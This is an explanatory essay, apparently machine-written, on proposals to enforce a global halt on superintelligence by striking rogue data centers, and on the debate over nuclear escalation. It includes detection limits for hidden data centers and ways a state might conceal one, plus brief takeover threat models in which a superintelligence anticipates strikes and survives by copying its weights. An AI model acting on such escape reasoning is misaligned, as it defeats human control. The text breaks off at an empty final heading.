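# Military Enforcement of a Halt on Advanced AI: The Proposal to Strike Rogue Data Centers and the Dispute over Escalation

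## Background: data centers, a global halt and the threat of force

Military enforcement of a halt on advanced AI is the proposal that states should stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, by agreement if possible, and be ready to attack the facilities of anyone who continues it. Superintelligence (ASI), which nobody has built, is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Researchers generally expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, to come first. In this debate, a halt means an enforced worldwide stop, with no fixed end date, to AI development that could lead to superintelligence.

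Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, brought the idea of striking rogue data centers to a wide public in a March 2023 TIME article. He meant data centers that train or run AI in defiance of a halt, whether or not the host state signed the agreement. People have since argued about whether preventing extinction can justify risking nuclear war, whether threats of force would help maintain a halt or undermine it, whether such force would be lawful, and how talk of bombing has affected the case for a halt.

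### Why the buildings matter

Computers train a model by processing enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusting the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers, to improve its output. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty estimates that about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that researchers use as a standard for comparison, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single H100 would need more than three hundred years for a run of that size. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days at full speed, but closer to a month in practice. The chips exchange results throughout the run, so developers mostly keep them close together.

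*AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes warehouses of specialized chips that use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. The largest site had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW). A 1,000 MW site uses as much electricity as around a million American homes.

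Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors, where satellites can see it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the group measures chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images to estimate how much power a site can use. By September 2026 it had covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than a private group working from images and permits.

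The chips can also be traced, because anyone who wants a large stock of advanced ones has to go through a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. MIRI chose hardware as its point of control for this reason, and because software is much harder to monitor.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the lower size limit for detecting data centers at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 MW. In the analysis they rely on, a classifier working from satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. At 100, the whole facility fits inside a 12-meter container. The 10 MW figure rests on that single analysis and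 assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data center. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Powering a site off the public grid might help a state hide it, since some naval reactors already generate as much power as 100,000 H100s need.

Training runs also become harder to detect as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three, which is below the size that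 satellites reliably find. The draft would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs, largely to slow this algorithmic progress.

A big data center is easy to hit for the same reasons it is easy to find. It cannot move, and its cooling plant and electrical substation sit in the open. The chips need both to run, so an attacker does not have to destroy the halls that house them. An attack only causes delay, because a state that still has chips, or can get them, can rebuild in a couple of years. It also has good reason to make the next site smaller and better hidden.

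### Why advocates want the halt to cover every country

The case for a worldwide ban, as MIRI's researchers make it, runs in four steps:

1. Developers do not know how to give an AI the goals they want. An automated process sets the weights, and nobody can yet read off from them why a model acts as it does or how it would act in a new situation.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could take power from humanity permanently and probably kill everyone, whichever country built it.
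3. If one country stops, others carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would buy perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.
4. A ban therefore has to hold everywhere, including in non-signatories (states that have not joined the agreement), and somebody has to be willing to enforce it on those that refuse.

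The first two steps are the advocates' premise, and they are contested. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares hold that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Many experts put the risk far lower. Scher and colleagues themselves put a common estimate at around 10%. They cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction and the other 62% gave less. They argue that 10% is already intolerable, because regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere impose strict safeguards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. That is a good argument for burdensome precautions. It is weaker when the precaution is an air strike, which can cause a catastrophe of its own.

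The third step depends on how close the runner-up is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which suggests a lead of more than six months. But the Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, which was close to the frontier in 2025, so having less hardware has not meant a proportionate delay.

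People who oppose a national ban also argue that stopping at home only hands the lead to someone else. This argument can support either a global ban or no ban until everyone agrees to one.

MIRI's researchers think a coalition led by the United States and China would bring in nearly all other states by offering security guarantees and access to permitted AI, and by sanctioning reluctant ones. They would reserve force for any that still refused to join.

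### Deterrence, compellence, prevention and pre-emption

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by threatening to punish them if they do. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, and neither attacked the other.

Compellence means using threats to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. The word comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. For example, in October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba and threatened worse until the Soviet Union removed missiles it had already put there. Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence, because a government that has been deterred can claim it never meant to act, while one that has been compelled has to back down publicly.

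A threat to strike rogue data centers is meant to deter if the government has not yet built anything. Once the chips are installed and the training run is under way, the same threat becomes a demand to switch off something expensive that the government may regard as vital to its security.

The other two terms differ in how soon the danger is expected. Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen. The usual example is June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt would have struck. Preventive force is used against a danger that may arise later. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons they feared it had or would acquire. American officials called the invasion pre-emptive, but no Iraqi attack was imminent.

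The same loose usage recurs in the AI debate. MIRI writes that states which grasp the danger may act "preemptively" against others trying to build superintelligence. By the definitions above, a strike on a data center that is months or years away from a dangerous system would be preventive. But as Scher and colleagues themselves stress, the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities. They take this as a reason to set limits early, but it also means that a government ordering a strike could not show that the danger was imminent.

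### Before training ends and after

The proposed strikes on data centers are meant to destroy them before they produce a dangerous AI. Trying to stop a superintelligence that is already running would probably be hopeless.

Destroying a data center can stop a training run in progress, because the run cannot continue without the thousands of chips there. A finished model, however, is a file that can be copied. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a copy can run on a small fraction of the chips that trained it. Bombing the data center after training would therefore leave any copies stored elsewhere intact. A superintelligent model would also, by definition, be better than its attackers at planning, and could have foreseen the attack and prepared for it.

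Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must intervene before training. Once an AI exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, a halt would also have to police everyday use of chips, which would be far more intrusive. The time available to intervene is the breakout time, the period between a state's decision to violate a halt and the creation of a dangerous AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets existing chips keep running under supervision, which they accept shortens the breakout time. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to start again.

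In practice, the line between training a model and running it is blurry. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and anyone who obtains a copy can resume training elsewhere. Much of current training also involves having the model carry out tasks, so a capable system is already acting inside its developer's computers before anyone declares it finished. An attacker who waits for proof that a training run is dangerous may therefore act too late.

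### Where policy stands in December 2026

No agreement to halt advanced AI exists. MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 that proposed limits on the size of training runs, but acknowledged that the political will to adopt it was missing.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk. The decision to hold a new round of safety talks came at a May summit in Beijing, according to Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September, officials held a first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement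 (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December.

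None of this limits what either country may train. MIRI lists secure channels between officials among the early stages of its path to a treaty, so an advocate can see the talks as a start, but the later stages look remote. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

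US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on September 23 to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violators. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would cover much of what others call AGI. The summary calls for the United States to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, work with allies and export controls, and contains no military measures. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause in the US without an international agreement.

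The bill has not passed. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and was still there on December 2, when Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. To become law, it would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

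## The 2023 TIME article and what its author said it meant

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article in reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed.

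Yudkowsky refused. He thought a six-month pause was better than none and respected the people who supported it, but objected that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". TIME gave him one day to write a reply and published it on March 29, 2023, under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

He objected to a six-month pause partly because he thought it was too short. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to bring AI to its 2023 level, and he guessed that making superintelligence safe could take at least half that long. He argued that they would also have to succeed on the first attempt, since a failure would leave no one alive to learn from it. Nobody could calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lay, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

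Yudkowsky had earlier seen little point in proposing a halt. In a 2021 discussion, he said a worldwide shutdown would require far more cooperation than humanity could plausibly achieve. In an interview the day after the article appeared, he explained that friends had since told him people outside the tech industry were quite open to the idea. He still thought governments were very unlikely to adopt it, but he felt it was undignified not even to say what they ought to do.

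The interviewer suggested that Yudkowsky was crying wolf, since he agreed that existing models were not dangerous, and asked why he had not waited for one that was. Yudkowsky replied that by then AI might be embedded in everything, which would make stopping harder both politically and technically. A cap on training would also gain less time if governments set it later, at a higher level of capability, because better algorithms would keep making the permitted runs more powerful.

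### The demands

Most of the article is about the danger of advanced AI. The demands take up three paragraphs near the end, shortly after an email from Yudkowsky's partner about a child losing a tooth.

Yudkowsky wrote that the moratorium on large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide", and had to bind governments and militaries as well as companies. He argued that if the United States went first, China would need to see that it was not seeking an advantage. China would hardly believe that if the Pentagon kept training its own models. Yudkowsky was inclined to allow one exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet, and kept below the level at which it could talk or plan, but he would have dropped it at once if it complicated matters. In the interview he said he wanted the exemption because he hoped biology could make people more intelligent,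 which seemed to him much safer than making an extremely intelligent machine.

He wanted governments to shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. This goes further than MIRI's later draft treaty, which would let existing chips keep running under supervision. He also wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and to lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved. He gave no figure for the cap. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10²³ within three years to hold capability steady.

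To prevent evasion, Yudkowsky also called for immediate agreements between countries to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and for tracking every GPU sold.

If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" and "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He did not specify how big the cluster had to be, how good the intelligence had to be, who would give the order, or whether warnings or sanctions would come first.

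In the last of the three paragraphs, on diplomacy, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should describe the problem as a contest between nations or an arms race. He wanted states to announce that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

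The first half of that sentence, which ranks extinction as worse than a full nuclear exchange, is the easier half to accept, because a nuclear exchange could kill billions of people but would probably leave survivors. The second half is about trading one risk for another. Whether that is wise depends on how large each risk is and how much a strike would reduce the danger from AI, and Yudkowsky gave no numbers for any of these in the passage.

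### Headlines and a question at the White House

The trade press put the air strike in its headlines. DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* quoted Yudkowsky directly. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* had a milder title, but its text said he argued that rogue data centers "must be destroyed", which turns a willingness to act in one case into a general duty. Business Insider led with his call to "shut it all down".

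VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* went furthest, claiming that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to "nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". It also argued against him, saying that an American air strike on a Chinese data center, or a Chinese strike on one in Texas, would start a war. It pointed out that the Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, so neither country could be expected to tolerate a bombing. It added that nuclear weapons exist and their effects are known, whereas a superintelligence might never arrive, and that the systems of 2023 had no real mind. VICE thought it absurd that one nuclear superpower could persuade another to give up AI.

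VICE assumed that the United States and China would be on opposite sides. Yudkowsky hoped both would join the agreement, and soon afterward used Russia as his example of a country outside it. But he had also written that the policy might start with the United States alone, and had not said what should happen if China then declined to join, so VICE's scenario is a fair one to raise.

On March 30 Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the subject at a White House press briefing (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means ...*). According to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), he first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the open letter wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to a blueprint for AI rights that the administration had released the previous October. Doocy then quoted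 Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". Jean-Pierre and others laughed. Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She answered that there was "a comprehensive process in place".

Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction but did not ask her about the policies he proposed. The warning reached the White House briefing room a day after publication, but the administration did not have to take a position on a halt, let alone on air strikes.

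### The argument on the forums

Users of the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, who had followed the subject for years, read the article most closely. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, and the Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter complained that Yudkowsky, a very prominent member of the community, was asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. He saw this as crude utilitarian reasoning, in which a quick calculation of expected value leads someone to endorse extreme measures. He edited his comment after another user asked him to clarify that Yudkowsky wanted a policy for certain circumstances and was not calling for any particular strike now. Someone else wanted the movement's leading figures to condemn Yudkowsky for advocating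 "state-sponsored terrorism".

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had proposed nothing unusual for anyone who believes, as many in the movement do, that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Governments have long treated air strikes on nuclear facilities as an option. In the defenders' view, he was unusual only in being frank about it. One of them expected that force would seldom be necessary, because once the major powers had agreed on a halt, smaller countries would give in to diplomacy or sanctions. That is plausible for small countries, but it offers little reassurance about nuclear-armed ones, where the danger of war is greatest.

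Some readers judged the plan by how likely they thought extinction was. One commenter granted that it made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, thought extinction more than 99% likely if nothing changed, but he put the probability below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane". Others on LessWrong doubted that the number mattered so much, arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify treating AI at least as severely as nuclear or biological weapons. Some of them worried more about whether government involvement would make the situation worse.

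People also disagreed about how ordinary readers would react to the article. One forum user sent it to four friends who did not work on AI, and acknowledged that this was not a survey. The first friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but accepted that caution made sense. The second agreed that safeguards were necessary but found the article overwrought and the argument incomplete. A more pointed complaint was that Yudkowsky should have worked out a detailed proposal with policy experts before presenting a mass audience with vague references to air strikes and nuclear conflict.

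### What Yudkowsky said he had meant

Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter over the next two days. On March 30 he responded to the accusation that he had called for violence. He argued that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, that sanctions can starve families, and that a treaty states mean to enforce may lead to a war that kills people. He said he had been blunt about this so that opponents could honestly argue that the harm was too great. He also distinguished lawful force from violence in the ordinary sense, a distinction he returned to in a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

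The next day he said he had meant that allies should destroy the data center with conventional weapons, even if its host country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. The "risk of nuclear exchange" in the article, he said, was the risk that the other country would start one. He did not want his own side to use nuclear weapons first: "The taboo against first use of nuclear weapons continues to make sense to me."

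Yudkowsky thought people had misread him because others had told them what to see, but that cannot be the whole explanation. A LessWrong user defending him observed that some readers there seemed to have reached the nuclear reading on their own after going through the article quickly. The mistake is easy to make because Yudkowsky used "nuclear" in one sentence to describe both the allied countries and the exchange they should be willing to risk, without saying who would fire.

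Yudkowsky also said he had spelled this out because a country should announce in advance what would make it use force, since its rivals may otherwise guess wrong. He asked readers to suppose that Britain, the United States and China believed large training runs might annihilate humanity, and that Russia was building a large GPU farm. He argued that the three would not let Russia proceed, even if Russia was certain to answer a strike with nuclear weapons, so it would be very dangerous for Russia to think a nuclear threat would make them back down. He added that this would hold even if the three were wrong about AI, because Russia would still need to know what they believed and how they would act on it.

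This is a standard argument about deterrence and a good one within limits, but his historical support for it is uneven. He claimed that both world wars began because countries had been unclear about what would make them fight. The claim has some force for 1914, when Britain did not make its position clear to Germany until very late. In 1939, however, Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence five months before Germany invaded, but Hitler appears to have doubted that Britain would honor the guarantee. An explicit warning only helps if the other side believes it, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power over a computer facility would be hard to believe. Russia could also issue an equally explicit warning, and then both governments would be publicly committed to war.

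Critics pointed out that arms control treaties generally bind only the states that join them, and Yudkowsky conceded that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to announce that it would strike a non-signatory. He offered Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. A commenter under a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* replied that Osirak could not serve as a precedent because the attack was unlawful and no treaty had sanctioned it, though he thought Israel had been right to carry it out. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another user noted that Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

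Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to adopt his plan. He presented it as a last resort after twenty years of looking for alternatives, and as something a group of nuclear-armed countries could do if their people decided they wanted to live.

### Treaty enforcement or attacks on outsiders

People who defended the article often described the air strikes as a way to enforce a treaty. TIME's later profile, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, likewise summed up the proposal as multinational agreements that would allow governments to destroy a rogue data center "in the case of violations".

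That is a softer proposal than the one he made. In the article, the country that risks an air strike is "outside the agreement", and on March 31 he used the word "non-signatory". He never discussed what to do about a member that cheated, though he would presumably have treated it at least as harshly. He caused some of the confusion by writing of the moratorium "being violated" by a country that had never accepted it, and by using the word "rogue", which suggests someone breaking a rule that applies to them.

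One forum user took "rogue" to mean a terrorist cell or another group without government backing. Yudkowsky wrote about a country building the cluster, so this cannot be the main case he meant. Another user pointed out that this reading would change little, because unless the group worked from a ship on the high seas, its computers would be on some state's territory, and bombing them would be a serious incursion into that state.

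A better defense compares AI with biological weapons. One commenter argued that if a country refused to join the convention that bans them and openly built an arsenal, the members might well respond with sanctions and eventually force. Perhaps they would, but the record on nuclear weapons suggests more restraint. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons without anyone bombing their facilities to stop them. Forum users cited strikes on Iraq and Syria, but each was the decision of a single country that was not acting under a treaty.

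The plan also depends on attacking countries that have not signed. Yudkowsky wrote that it would not be viable if every country had to sign voluntarily. On his premises, a single holdout could doom everyone, so limiting strikes to members that cheated would not have met the objection. He was proposing that a coalition impose its rule on all other countries, by force if necessary, whatever the law on non-signatories may be.

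A LessWrong commenter asked whether supporters of the halt would agree to the bombing of an American data center if China and Russia accepted the halt and the United States refused. Under the proposal as Yudkowsky wrote it, they would have to agree, because he made no exception for his own country.

The clarifications did narrow the trigger for using force. In the article it was a country "building a GPU cluster", but two days later it was a data center "that might kill everyone on Earth". The second version sounds much easier to justify, but a government would have to know which data centers meet that description, and Yudkowsky himself insisted that nobody can calculate this in advance. A coalition would probably have to use something it can measure, such as the number of chips, and so return to the broader trigger.

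### "Bomb data centers" and "nuke data centers"

"Bomb data centers" is a fair paraphrase of Yudkowsky's proposal if it includes his conditions. He wanted governments to be prepared to bomb a large data center in a country that had rejected a worldwide halt. Without the conditions, the phrase wrongly suggests that he wanted somebody to start bombing the data centers of 2023, or that he would have accepted one country or a few individuals doing it on their own.

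LessWrong users disputed whether the article was a call for violence. One said it was not, because treaties with clear terms and known penalties tend to prevent shooting. Another answered that threatening to bomb a country that had never signed was as plainly violent as "your money or your life". As one participant complained, they were mostly arguing about a word, since both sides agreed on what Yudkowsky wanted governments to do. A third user gave the most exact description, saying the article called for establishing norms that would probably lead to a preemptive war if other nations rejected the terms. That description is accurate, except that "preemptive" should be "preventive".

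Yudkowsky did not suggest using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them first, in the article or afterwards, so "nuke data centers" misdescribes his proposal. VICE had no basis in his text for writing otherwise.

VICE's headline is harder to judge. Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, but the headline replaces extinction with "developing advanced AI". He considers the two nearly equivalent. Most readers don't, so to them the headline makes him sound willing to accept nuclear war to stop a new product. VICE also wrote that he wanted the great powers not to stop short of a full nuclear exchange, whereas he wrote in TIME only that they should accept "some risk" of one.

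A commenter on *That Alien Message*, a forum post about an animated version of one of Yudkowsky's stories, wrote that Yudkowsky had implied we should be "willing to cause nuclear war to enforce his priorities". This overstates what he wrote in TIME, because accepting some risk of a war is different from being willing to cause one. But his clarification brought him closer to that position. In the Russian example, nuclear retaliation is certain, and the three allies believe only that large training runs carry "some risk" of annihilating humanity. He still expected them to strike, and wanted them to announce well in advance that they would. He did not say whether the retaliation would be a single warhead or a full exchange, but in either case the allies would knowingly provoke a nuclear response, which is more than he had asked of anyone in TIME.

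## A nuclear-armed state builds a data center: is the risk of war worth accepting?

In April 2026 Yudkowsky revised his Russian example to use a much weaker country. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals AI chips and builds an unmonitored data center despite a worldwide ban. He wants diplomats to tell its government that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that conventional weapons will destroy the data center unless North Korea shuts it down. If diplomacy fails, he wants the strike to go ahead.

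Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond to a strike with nuclear weapons, because that "wouldn't end well for them", but he would accept the risk. He thinks the fear that one country might use nuclear weapons first should not allow that country to wreck an arrangement protecting all life on Earth.

He chose a case that favors his argument. North Korea has few warheads, and China, its main trading partner and oldest ally, is one of the countries making the threat. His scenario leaves out Russia, which signed a mutual defense treaty with North Korea in 2024.

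In March 2023, soon after the TIME article, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined the roles reversed. In this scenario, Xi Jinping announces that AI is an imminent threat to human existence and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will launch air strikes on data centers in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply below 1%, because American officials would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and from any other government that saw the tactic work. They would probably speed up AI research in the hope of a defense against nuclear weapons, neglect safety, and start hiding data centers where bombs could not reach them. At the deadline, China would either back down, having made matters worse, or bomb California and perhaps start a nuclear war.

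In this version, a single rival makes the demand, and there is no ban for the United States to break. The critic knew that Yudkowsky had in mind a treaty among many countries, but argued that if a nuclear power refused to join or negotiate, the members would end up in Xi's position. That seems right for a holdout as strong as the United States, but less convincing for North Korea, which could hardly keep itself supplied with food and fuel for long if China opposed it.

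### The expected-loss test

One forum user asked defenders of the article how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data center, and how much of the danger from AI the bombing would remove. Those questions lead to a simple test with four quantities:

- p is the chance that the data center causes human extinction if everyone leaves it alone.
- r is the chance that a strike prevents that extinction.
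- q is the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war.
- f is the share of humanity that the war would kill.

Without a strike, the expected loss is a fraction p of humanity. With a strike, the data center still causes extinction with probability p × (1 − r), and the risk of war adds an expected loss of q × f. A strike therefore lowers expected deaths if p is greater than q × f ÷ r.

Suppose that a strike has an even chance of working (r = 0.5) and a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war (q = 0.1), and that the war would kill 60% of humanity (f = 0.6). The break-even p is then 12%. With a world population of roughly 8 billion, the results are:

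| Chance of extinction (p) | Expected deaths the strike prevents | Expected deaths the strike causes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 billion | 480 million | Strike |
| 12% | 480 million | 480 million | Even |
| 10% | 400 million | 480 million | Hold back, narrowly |
| 1% | 40 million | 480 million | Hold back |

The formula double-counts a few deaths, since people who die in the war cannot also die because of the AI. Correcting for that lowers the break-even point from 12% to about 11%.

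Someone at 90% would still favor the strike if the chance of nuclear war were as high as 75%, while someone at 1% would favor it only if that chance were below 1%. At 10%, the answer is of little use, because raising r from 0.5 to 0.65 reverses it.

The test is also hard to pass in Yudkowsky's 2023 example, where Russia was certain to retaliate. If q is 1 and the retaliation becomes a war that kills 60% of humanity, a strike with a 50% chance of success fails the test even for someone who is sure that the data center would kill everyone. It passes only if the strike is more likely to work, the nuclear exchange stays small, or future generations count as well.

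Nobody has bombed a nuclear power to stop a training run, so the values of q and r are guesses. There is more evidence about f, but it is less settled than many people assume.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The 60% figure comes from a 2022 study in *Nature Food*. Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict* reports the study's central estimate that famine after a full-scale war between the United States, Russia and their allies would kill more than 5 billion people, about 63% of the world's population. Burning cities would send up to 150 million metric tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, blocking sunlight for years and cutting the calories the world gets from crops by as much as 90%. The explosions would kill about 360 million people, so hunger would cause nearly all the deaths.

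The 63% figure may be too low, because the model used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, and its 5.3 billion famine deaths are about 80% of that. Setting f to 0.8 raises the break-even p to 16%.

Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise so high. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that since the 1980s, researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally have not. Ross suspects that institutional interests have shaped the disagreement. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the effects on society, and did not assess radioactive fallout. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

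If hardly any soot reached the upper atmosphere, and the 360 million people killed by the explosions were most of the dead, f would be about 0.05 and the break-even p would fall to 1%. The threshold can therefore vary from 1% to 16% depending on assumptions about soot alone.

A war with North Korea would presumably be smaller. In the closest case in the same study, India and Pakistan use 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill 27 million people and famine threatens another 255 million, together around 4% of humanity. With f at 0.04, the break-even p is 0.8%. North Korea has half as many warheads, though some are probably much more powerful, and the figure assumes that no other nuclear power joins in. Many of the deaths would also be in South Korea and Japan, and the test doesn't account for whether they had agreed to the strike.

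### Whose probability of extinction?

Published estimates of the danger from AI range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates by well-known researchers: 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, above 95% for Yudkowsky, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun. Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for the same line of research.

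*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, and it also asked directly about extinction. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. With the break-even p at 12%, a strike is worth the risk if p equals the mean but not if it equals the median. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers, and how much a government should defer to that minority is not a statistical question.

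More recent forecasts don't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Their median estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. Their estimate for extinction alone would be lower, since the question also covered catastrophes that humanity survives. Among 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, but people who expect such a catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing it.

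*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that some low estimates come from unfamiliarity, because many AI experts in its survey knew little about basic AI safety concepts. That is a reason to give those estimates less weight, but it doesn't show that the high ones are right. People are also bad at estimating such risks. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds.

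None of these figures is an estimate of p, because they cover AI as a whole over decades, and most of them include outcomes that many people would survive. If an AI takeover killed only half of humanity, a strike would prevent half as many deaths and the break-even p would double to 24%. North Korea's stolen chips might also be too few to produce anything dangerous. But an unpunished violation could lead other countries to abandon the ban, and a fair estimate of p would include the danger from what they then built. Yudkowsky appears to mean this when he talks of letting North Korea shatter the arrangement.

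### What the test leaves out

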